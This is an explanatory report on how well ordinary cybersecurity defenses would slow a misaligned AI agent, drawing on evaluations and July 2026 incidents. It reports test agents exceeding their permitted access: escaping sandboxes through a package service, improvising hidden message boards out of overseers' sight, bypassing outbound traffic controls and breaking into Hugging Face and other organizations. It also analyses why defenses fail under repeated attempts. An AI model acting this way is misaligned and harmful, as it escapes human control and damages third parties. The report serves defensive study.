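# Which ordinary cybersecurity defenses would slow a misaligned autonomous AI agent

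## What changes when the intruder is an AI agent

Standard cybersecurity defenses were developed to stop human intruders, mostly criminals and spies. Memory safety prevents a program from reading or overwriting memory outside its own share. Fast patching means installing fixes soon after a flaw becomes public. A zero trust network checks identity and permission for every request, even those from inside the network. Compute access controls restrict who can use the large stocks of processors that run AI models. Intrusion detection watches systems for signs of a break-in so that someone can respond.

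An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps to pursue a goal without a person directing each step. An agent is misaligned when its actions go against what its developers or operators intended, either because it has a goal of its own or because it pursues an assigned task by forbidden means. In the 2026 incidents, agents pursued assigned tasks by forbidden means. In July, agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running in an internal test of hacking skill broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes this to the models' attempts to solve the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real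 organizations during tests. The company found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. An agent with a hidden aim might behave differently, for example by acting more quietly, so these incidents are better evidence of what agents can do than of how such an agent would behave.

### The stages of an intrusion

A break-in is a sequence of steps. *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, from the American defense contractor Lockheed Martin, gives a well-known list of seven steps an adversary must complete to reach an objective. The *Enterprise Framework* (2023), from the American nonprofit research organization MITRE, sorts attackers' techniques into fourteen finer categories. Four stages are enough for comparing defenses. The intruder first gains entry to a machine, then seeks more privileges, for example by turning an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's. The third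 stage is lateral movement, which means spreading from that machine to others on the same network. In the fourth, the intruder carries out the objective, such as copying data out or destroying it.

Intruders get through these stages using exploits or credentials. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or configuration. If the software's maintainers do not yet know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day and has no fix. A known vulnerability is public and usually has a fix, but some systems have not yet installed it. A credential is a password, token or key that proves an identity to a system, and an intruder who has a valid one may not need an exploit.

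Memory safety removes a class of vulnerabilities that intruders can use both to enter a system and to gain privileges. Fast patching hinders the same two stages by closing known vulnerabilities. Zero trust mainly limits lateral movement, because access to one machine no longer gives access to the next. Compute access controls can hinder the intruder's objective when that objective is to run more copies of a model or to keep one running. Intrusion detection applies to every stage, but it blocks nothing until a person or an automated system responds to the alarm.

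None of this depends on the intruder being human. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the techniques used in the July intrusion as mundane and only the autonomy as new. On that view, AI changes the speed, scale and cost of attacks but not their nature, so there is good reason to expect old defenses to keep some value. How much value they keep depends partly on where the agent starts.

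### Three starting positions

An agent outside the target has to gain access as any outside attacker would. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents were outsiders to the organizations they broke into, and they used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login.

An agent with legitimate access doesn't need to break in. Companies give agents accounts, tools and credentials to do useful work, and an agent that misuses them looks at first like an employee doing their job. OpenAI had given its test agents shared credentials for an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used those credentials to leave messages for one another without exploiting any vulnerability, so even a perfect perimeter defense would not have stopped them.

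In the remaining position, which is the worst for the developer, the agent runs on hardware the developer does not control. Someone may have stolen the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model and is needed to run a copy, or the agent may have copied them out itself. In the July intrusion, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, but the models ran on OpenAI's, so OpenAI could stop all use of the research model chiefly responsible. It could not have done so if the model had been running on hardware outside its control.

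An agent can be an insider and an outsider at once. OpenAI's agents were insiders at OpenAI and outsiders at Hugging Face, so they faced two quite different sets of defenses.

### Limits on people and limits on agents

Human attackers need sleep, can follow only so many leads at a time, know some systems and not others, cost money, and can go to prison. Defenders have relied on all of these limits, often without saying so.

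*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents at finding vulnerabilities, with permission, on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Everyone received a student-level account. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It ran for 16 hours with up to eight sub-agents working in parallel, though the researchers scored only the first ten hours, to match the time they had asked the professionals to work. Some versions cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional tester. OpenAI's Codex, using the same underlying model as one version of ARTEMIS, reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes. ARTEMIS kept working because the software around its model split the work into sessions, summarized progress and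 resumed. By the following summer, OpenAI had trained a research model specifically for persistence and found that its models rarely gave up on a test task.

Skill has also become easier to obtain. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine overnight, and had a complete working exploit by morning. Every copy of a model has the same skill from the start, while a human expert takes years to train and can work in only one place at a time.

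An AI agent has no liberty or savings to lose, so it has no direct counterpart to a human intruder's fear of arrest. Any restraint has to come from its training and instructions, and that restraint varies. In Anthropic's incidents, the newest of three models stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest recognized that the systems were real and continued. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

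The loss of deterrence matters for any defense that works by making attacks take more effort. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), which proposes using decoys to waste an attacker's effort, acknowledges that the amount needed depends on how much the attacker values the target. A thief can be expected to give up on a safe that costs more to open than its contents are worth, but it is much harder to predict when an agent will give up on a test question, particularly when its operator pays for the computing. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to start probing its sandbox, the isolated environment that limited its outside access.

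These differences do not by themselves give the attacker the advantage. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats speed and scale as changes in tempo that leave people less time to respond, and finds no measured advantage for either side. Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face reported that AI-assisted analysis let it reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of days.

Agents also have limits. They need hardware, and whoever controls it can switch them off. They can also act on false beliefs about their situation. In one case, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live, and the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise. One model, Mythos 5, first reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly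 because the systems gave the year as 2026. A defender might exploit such confusion with decoys, but in this case the confusion removed the model's reason to hold back.

An AI agent's behavior also varies from run to run. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. An operator who watched a thousand runs would most likely have seen no break-ins.

Agents can also be clumsy. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) studied agents attacking and defending simulated practice networks. The attacking agent set off large numbers of alerts even though the researchers had told it to be stealthy, and the paper leaves open whether instructions alone can make an agent evasive. Lin and colleagues noted that agents had trouble with graphical interfaces and raised more false alarms than human professionals: 82% of the better ARTEMIS version's reports were valid, while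 eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid ones. The models in that comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that unreliability won't necessarily keep human criminals from using agents, because many successful attack tools were unreliable at first but still profitable at scale. Unreliability is even less of an obstacle with a misaligned agent, because no attacker has to decide to adopt it. The agent is already running, and if it fails it can often try again.

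### Barriers, friction and repeated attempts

Carlini and colleagues expect defenses "whose security value comes primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" to weaken considerably, because models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. Friction leaves a path open but makes it slow, costly or unlikely to work on one attempt, whereas a hard barrier leaves no usable path, so repeated attempts do not help.

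A little probability shows how far apart the two are. Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt (p) | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
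| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking a defense, a human team that gives up after twenty failures could reasonably call the defense sound, but five hundred attempts would almost certainly break it. Making the defense ten times stronger means the agent needs about ten times as many attempts, which may not cost much. When Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times to find flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the search cost under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions the agents took in the July intrusion failed, but together the actions still opened a path.

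Only defenses in the bottom row of the table hold against any number of attempts, and it is hard to know that a defense belongs there. Mythos Preview produced no working exploit that it could use from another machine in several thousand scans of the kernel, or core, of Linux. Carlini and colleagues credit this to the kernel's layered defenses. But a run of failures only puts an upper limit on p. After 3,000 independent failures, p could still be as high as about 0.1% at the 95% confidence level. The value of p also depends on the agent as much as on the defense. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times.

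Whether a defense is a hard barrier or only friction can depend on what the intruder already has. Carlini and colleagues list one technique as a hard barrier because it randomizes where the kernel sits in memory, so an intruder who can overwrite memory does not know what is there. In one of their own examples, though, Mythos Preview used a separate vulnerability to find the kernel's location and then used others to take over the machine. The technique blocks an intruder who has only the flaw that allows overwriting memory, but it is friction for one who has several flaws. Calling a defense a barrier is therefore accurate only if the report also states what the intruder is assumed to lack.

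An effective barrier can also lead an agent to look for another route. In OpenAI's test, agents did this when the intended route had a success rate at or near zero. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts, and some of those may have been impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

Defenses that only slow an intruder are more useful when someone is monitoring the system and can expel the intruder. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the agent expelled with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. Even if the agent would keep trying forever, its chance of succeeding before it is expelled is p/(p + d). If p is 1% and d is 9%, that chance is 10%, whereas with no risk of expulsion the agent would almost certainly succeed eventually. An alarm raises d only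 if someone acts on it.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts have causes in common, which sometimes helps the defender. Suppose an agent can easily break into one of a hundred systems but has no usable path into the other ninety-nine. If it picks a system at random, its chance of getting in is 1%, as in the table, and making five hundred attempts on that system doesn't raise it. Copies of one model tend to repeat one another in this way. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy a different file to search because they otherwise risked finding the same bug hundreds of times.

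AI agents can share what they find during an attack, so p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, can rise as the attack goes on. During the July intrusion, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them where agents in later test runs could pick them up, which gave those agents better odds than the first. A success rate measured on isolated attempts may therefore be too low for a group of agents that pool their findings. OpenAI concludes that defenders should stop assuming that the limits of individual people's attention and coordination will constrain an attack.

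### When layers multiply

Defenders usually back up an imperfect defense with another. Three layers that each let through one attempt in ten will together let through one in a thousand if they fail independently. If a single flaw opens all three, they still let through one in ten, so the extra layers add no protection.

OpenAI's test environment had a weakness of this kind. The agents had no direct route to the internet, and when one tried to get out, the outbound traffic controls (rules on which outside destinations a machine may contact) blocked it. But the agents could use a package service that had internet access, and vulnerabilities in that service gave them a way around the controls. The sandbox and the traffic rules looked like separate protections, but both depended on that service. OpenAI now recommends multiple, overlapping and independent controls for each security objective.

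Its report adds that a group of agents facing such controls must get past all of them simultaneously, but this is too optimistic when an intruder can keep the access it has gained. In the three-layer example, if failure at any layer sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs a thousand attempts on average. If it can keep its position after crossing each layer and continue trying the next, it needs an average of ten attempts per layer, or thirty in all. Independent layers are then not enough, and the defender also has to remove the intruder's footholds. Credentials that expire quickly and regularly rebuilding machines from a clean copy both help, and neither requires anyone to have noticed the intruder first.

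## What offensive-security evaluations measure and what they leave out

The success rates in the previous section's table were made-up examples. Real ones have to come from offensive-security evaluations, in which researchers have an AI agent try to break into their own systems, or ones they have permission to attack, and record how far it gets. The three main designs are a single challenge, which gives the agent one target with a weakness in it; a cyber range, which is a simulated network built for practicing or measuring attacks and defense; and a test on a live network that people use for their daily work. Governments and AI developers run these tests mainly to find out how capable a model is, and a test can do that well while being almost no help to a defender deciding what to install.

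### Single challenges

Most single challenges borrow their format from capture-the-flag hacking competitions. The agent must exploit a weakness in the target to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Producing the flag counts as success, so a program can do the grading. Nobody defends the target during the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

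Many of these tasks are now too easy for the strongest agents. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates that only six tasks in the suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes).

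Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, gave people a set of challenges, eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in security. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

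Despite the title, no novices took part in this second round. The researchers infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could have got the same result, which seems fair because they did almost nothing themselves. For a misaligned agent, how little the humans contributed matters more than whether a novice could repeat the result.

The RAND team also observed one model find a target that a different model had already partly broken into, and use that progress to save time and money. Sperisen and colleagues infer that agents may get into a system faster and more cheaply if its owner has only partially patched it or has not fully cleaned up after an earlier incident. This is plausible, but they did not set out to test partial patching and have not measured its effect.

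Some newer single-target tests do not plant a weakness for the model to find. For example, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asks a model to reach a goal by attacking current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the top tier, Elite. Something in the Elite products stopped the model, at least with that budget, but a failed challenge does not identify what it was.

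All of these tests examine one skill at a time, as does ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning vulnerabilities into working exploits. An agent that passes has shown that it can exploit a vulnerability, but the test contains no second machine to move to and no monitoring that could detect the agent. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons the institute began building its own ranges.

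### Ranges without defenders

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the institute's first two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a plant. The agent starts with access to the network, so neither range measures how hard it is to break in. Experts arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain, which guarantees that a path exists. The score is the number of steps completed. Neither range has active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent isn't penalized for triggering alerts.

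The study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run reached step 22, about two-thirds of the steps, but AISI estimated that a human expert would need only about six of the full attack's 14 hours to get that far. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of seven steps, and no run got past three.

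Those figures are now out of date. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate range, with a larger budget of 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish the industrial range, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and that the result was therefore weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. By May a newer version of the same model had finished both ranges.

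Giving the same model a larger token budget also helped. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI did not see the gains level off. The operator needed no special skill to get this improvement. A score on a range therefore describes an agent with a particular budget, and an agent may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

### A hardened range with no planted path

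By December 2026 AISI had a much harder test, a simulated company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

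The fictional company does sensitive research. Its corporate, management and research systems each have a separate installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them. Endpoint protection software looks for and blocks malicious activity on individual machines. The agent started on an attacker's machine connected to the network, with no credentials for the company's accounts. To succeed, it had to obtain the scrambled form of the main administrator password for the research systems.

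| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (corporate) | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (corporate) | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
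| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, the slightly older model, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The evaluation measured the models' capabilities with OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking turned off, so it doesn't show what the models would do for a member of the public.

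This is strong evidence against relying on good configuration alone, but weaker evidence about any particular control, because several were missing or broken. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the gaps. No human or AI security team was watching or responding. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials from the rest of the system, was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The network had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations depend on.

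A configuration error in the router also let the agents reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines, so these runs don't show whether that boundary would otherwise have held. They also don't show how much each control contributed to the 15.4 hours. Signing the internal traffic might have added ten of those hours and endpoint protection none, or the other way round.

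### Where agents fail

Agents do less well on *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a large public benchmark from Fudan University in China that tests entry and later stages separately. The entry test used 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities, and in the hardest setting the agent received only a web address. It had to produce evidence of a real effect, such as a random string read from the application's database. The test of later stages used eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, of which only 43 were on a viable attack route. The agent received the address of one entry point, and marker files showed which machines it had taken over.

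The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, found 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities and completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. With more concrete hints, these averages rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. The best agents took over nearly all of some networks but never got beyond the entry point on others.

The reasons agents failed are more useful to a defender than their average scores. In the web applications, agents tended to explore only the shallow parts. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Inside the networks, agents spent much of their effort on machines with no exploitable weakness. In one task, an agent took over a company wiki containing credentials for the next system, but failed to search the wiki properly. Results also varied between runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 gave up on a vulnerable service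 after a standard attack tool failed, but in another it wrote its own exploit and got in.

Defenders should be careful about counting any of these failures as protection. One agent overlooked credentials in a wiki, but another may find them, as an agent did with the exposed credentials in the July intrusion. Time limits also affect which attempts count as failures. Liu and colleagues stopped each task after two hours, and all of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy would have counted as failures under that limit.

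Four of the eight Fudan ranges require the agent to get past defensive software, and in selected ranges a simulated defender reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. Antivirus software only slowed the agents in these runs. When it removed a malicious file, the agent could alter the file and quickly regain its position. Liu and colleagues conclude that blocking files by matching them against known malicious ones is often insufficient. But the agents also repeatedly contacted honeypots, decoy services that no legitimate user has reason to contact, and left warnings in the logs. A defender who was watching could have used this evidence.

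It is unclear how much the antivirus or the simulated defender lowered the success rate. The ranges with defenses also differ from the others in layout, number of machines and the techniques needed to get through them, and any of these differences could lower the score.

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in *Autonomous Adversary*, which used a smaller Windows network built to study lateral movement. They divided two intrusions into nine and ten steps and had a second model judge whether the agent had completed each one. The agent often failed even when experts had written the plan, in many cases because it issued faulty commands or mishandled credentials. The network had endpoint protection, but the first step of one intrusion was to turn off the monitoring and antivirus software, and the researchers did not compare results with and without the protection.

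### Tests on live networks

Simulations lack a live network's old machines, odd configurations and security measures chosen for practical reasons. Lin and colleagues compared agents with ten professional testers on a university's computer science network with 12 subnets, five of them reachable only through a private connection. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month, enforced patching deadlines and ran firewalls on individual machines. It required intrusion detection and more advanced endpoint software on systems it rated moderate or high risk.

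Success meant finding vulnerabilities. Each participant's total was the sum, over all valid findings, of a complexity score and a severity weight:

total = Σ (complexity + severity weight)

The severity weight ran from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. The complexity score combined how hard a flaw was to find and to exploit, with a small deduction for confirming a flaw without exploiting it. The winning professional scored 111.4, and ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, scored 95.2. ARTEMIS beat the winner on severity, 54 to 44, but trailed on complexity, 41.2 to 67.4.

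All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system-level or administrator access, so the university's standard measures kept none of them out. The scores cannot show which measures worked because they count only the flaws that participants found. They would not record that a firewall delayed someone for three hours and made them try elsewhere.

For safety, a researcher watched each agent and could end its session, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the logs for problems. Neither had the job of catching and expelling an intruder, so in the earlier formula p/(p + d), where d is the chance that an attempt gets the agent expelled, d was close to zero.

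The model's score in the study also depended heavily on the software around it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 53.2 inside ARTEMIS, 38.6 inside Codex and 19.4 inside a third framework, CyAgent. Yet on Cybench, a set of single challenges, GPT-5 scored almost the same in ARTEMIS (48.6%) as in CyAgent (45.9%). A defense that stopped GPT-5 in CyAgent might therefore not stop it in ARTEMIS, and testing only on single challenges would not have revealed the difference between the two frameworks.

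Owners can also use agents to test their own systems. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, and fixed several real problems. Such tests are a good way to find holes in one organization's defenses, but they give little idea of how much an intruder would have gained from each hole.

Realistic tests carry their own risks. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people outside the exercise. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

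### Why success on an undefended range cannot rank defenses

Suppose an agent completes an undefended cyber range in 60% of runs. One security product might lower that rate to 5%, and another might lower it only to 58%. The undefended test gives a defender choosing between them a baseline, but not the success rate with either product in place.

Comparing ranges doesn't help much either. Between The Last Ones and Zero Energy, AISI added security controls, removed the planted path and changed the goal, and the models changed too. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, the controls may have stopped it, or it may have been unable to find a path that hadn't been planted.

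Undefended ranges are especially poor tests of whether an agent would be detected. When alerts have no consequences, the agent has no reason to avoid triggering them, and it makes sense to scan everything as fast as possible. If defenders could remove it, the same agent might act more carefully, or it might carry on and lose its access. AISI acknowledged in April that its ranges could not show whether Mythos Preview would defeat a well-defended system. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

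### Switching one defense on and off

To measure a defense's effect, a researcher would run the same agent many times with the defense on and many times with it off, keeping the network, goal and budget the same, and compare the results. None of the evaluations above tests an individual control this way. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes closest, with experiments that added an automated defender. Attackers' success then fell to between 0% and 55%, according to Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, which is the developer's own account.

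Researchers testing a defense would need to record how often the agent succeeds, how much time and how many tokens it uses, and how early it triggers an alert. These measurements show whether the defense stops, delays or reveals the agent. The agent also needs a large token budget, because a small one can make a defense that only delays the agent appear to stop it. If a defense raises the tokens needed from 80 million to 160 million, an agent limited to 100 million will fail every time, but one limited to 200 million will get through.

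Ten runs per setting, the number behind several of AISI's results, would usually be too few to tell whether a defense works. If an agent succeeded six times without the defense and three times with it, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the defense did nothing. An 80% chance of detecting a true drop in the success rate from 60% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 40 runs with the defense and 40 without. Those 80 runs would cost roughly $13,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, a small expense compared with five months of building a range.

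GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds every time on Zero Energy, so removing a control can't raise its success rate, and any effect would appear only in the hours or tokens it uses. Adding a control, such as turning on Credential Guard or having a security team respond to alerts, could lower the success rate from 100%, which would let AISI measure the effect of that one change.

When defenses overlap, testing them one at a time can be misleading. If either of two controls is enough to block the only attack route, switching off just one changes nothing, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that both are useless. Including runs with both controls off avoids this mistake. Testing every combination takes four configurations for two controls and 32 for five, although a researcher can skip combinations that nobody would deploy.

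Some defenses are also much easier to switch on and off than others. An evaluator can remove a patch or a firewall rule in minutes, but testing memory safety this way requires two versions of the same program, one rewritten so that memory errors cannot occur. The rewrite may remove or introduce other flaws.

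## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and which controls held

In July 2026, AI agents moved through the live networks of two companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face, both of which had monitoring tools and security staff. Each company later published a detailed account. OpenAI also asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior between July 7 and 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Together, these accounts show which requests the defenses blocked, which they allowed, and how long people took to respond.

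### The test environment

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, in an internal OpenAI test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. OpenAI left off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, did not run on these tests either.

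The agents got out of the sandbox through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch packages.

### Warning signs in May and June

The trouble began during the training of earlier models. On May 8 an agent whose task depended on online files it couldn't reach tried to attack the package service. The attack failed, but the agent was able to write a file there. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. More agents found such notes and replied, and they began using the service as a message board. By May 26 agents had found a vulnerability that let them reach outside websites through the service. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

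On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents continued until their traffic knocked out the package service on July 4. While investigating the outage, responders found an administrator account that the agents had created. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the functions known to be vulnerable and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC), an agent reached the internet again through the rebuilt service.

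Rebuilding had also wiped the message board, but the agents soon made another by writing messages as folder names, using a function that required no login. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board and internet route existed, and OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels. Restoring a machine from a clean copy removes an intruder's files and accounts but doesn't change what the model has learned.

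### From one worker to several clusters

On July 9 two agents independently took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound traffic controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package service. The agents took over a benchmark application and used it as a base outside OpenAI. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left the application open to anyone without a login. A day later one of the agents found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials.

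Those credentials belonged to ordinary users, but they allowed the agents to upload datasets, which Hugging Face's servers process automatically. Early on July 11 the agents used a flaw in that processing to read files, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems, from one of the processing machines, or workers. About eleven and a half hours later they used a second flaw to run their own commands on a worker.

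Hugging Face manages its workers with Kubernetes, software that runs programs across groups of machines called clusters. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters. They eventually ran commands on 41 workers. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, messaging platform and code storage, and downloaded four private code repositories.

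Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and 13, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The total includes actions taken to build a base outside OpenAI. In *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT services company noze gives daily counts, including 1,135 actions on July 10, when the agents were mostly looking for a way in, and 7,677 on Saturday, July 11, when they found one. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack over time.

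The damage was small for an intrusion that got so far. The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. Hugging Face's security team cut off the intruders' network access on July 13. The last action the team recovered was at 14:14 that day, about 46 hours after the first command on a worker.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

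Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data.

At 12:03 on July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, took over an underlying machine through a known vulnerability in the Linux kernel, and gained administrator rights on a research cluster.

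OpenAI's investigators also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in on its own systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this exchange was when OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role the next day.

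OpenAI took longer to shut the model down completely than to stop the test, even though it controlled all the hardware involved. By July 23 it had ended the known workloads that used the research model's family and locked away the weights. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, then found one more version from the same family still running and shut that down on July 29.

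### Blocked traffic and permitted services

The outbound traffic controls worked as OpenAI had configured them. They blocked a direct connection even from an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, so they didn't depend on the sandbox staying secure. They failed because the rules allowed traffic to a service that could itself reach the internet.

The July 5 repair also blocked the route it was designed to close. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service returned errors. But the agents found another way through after about a day of renewed testing, so the repair only delayed them. Removing the service altogether would have closed every route through it, though it would also have made ordinary software installation harder for researchers.

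Hugging Face had a similar problem with outbound traffic. When it blocked direct connections, the agents relayed their traffic through an application hosted on Hugging Face's own public platform. They also passed commands and stolen data through public datasets, text-sharing sites and other free web services. noze points out that a filter that blocks websites with bad reputations would not have caught this, because these services have good reputations. The data loader checked web addresses against an approved list, but the list did not apply to files already on the worker, which the agents read.

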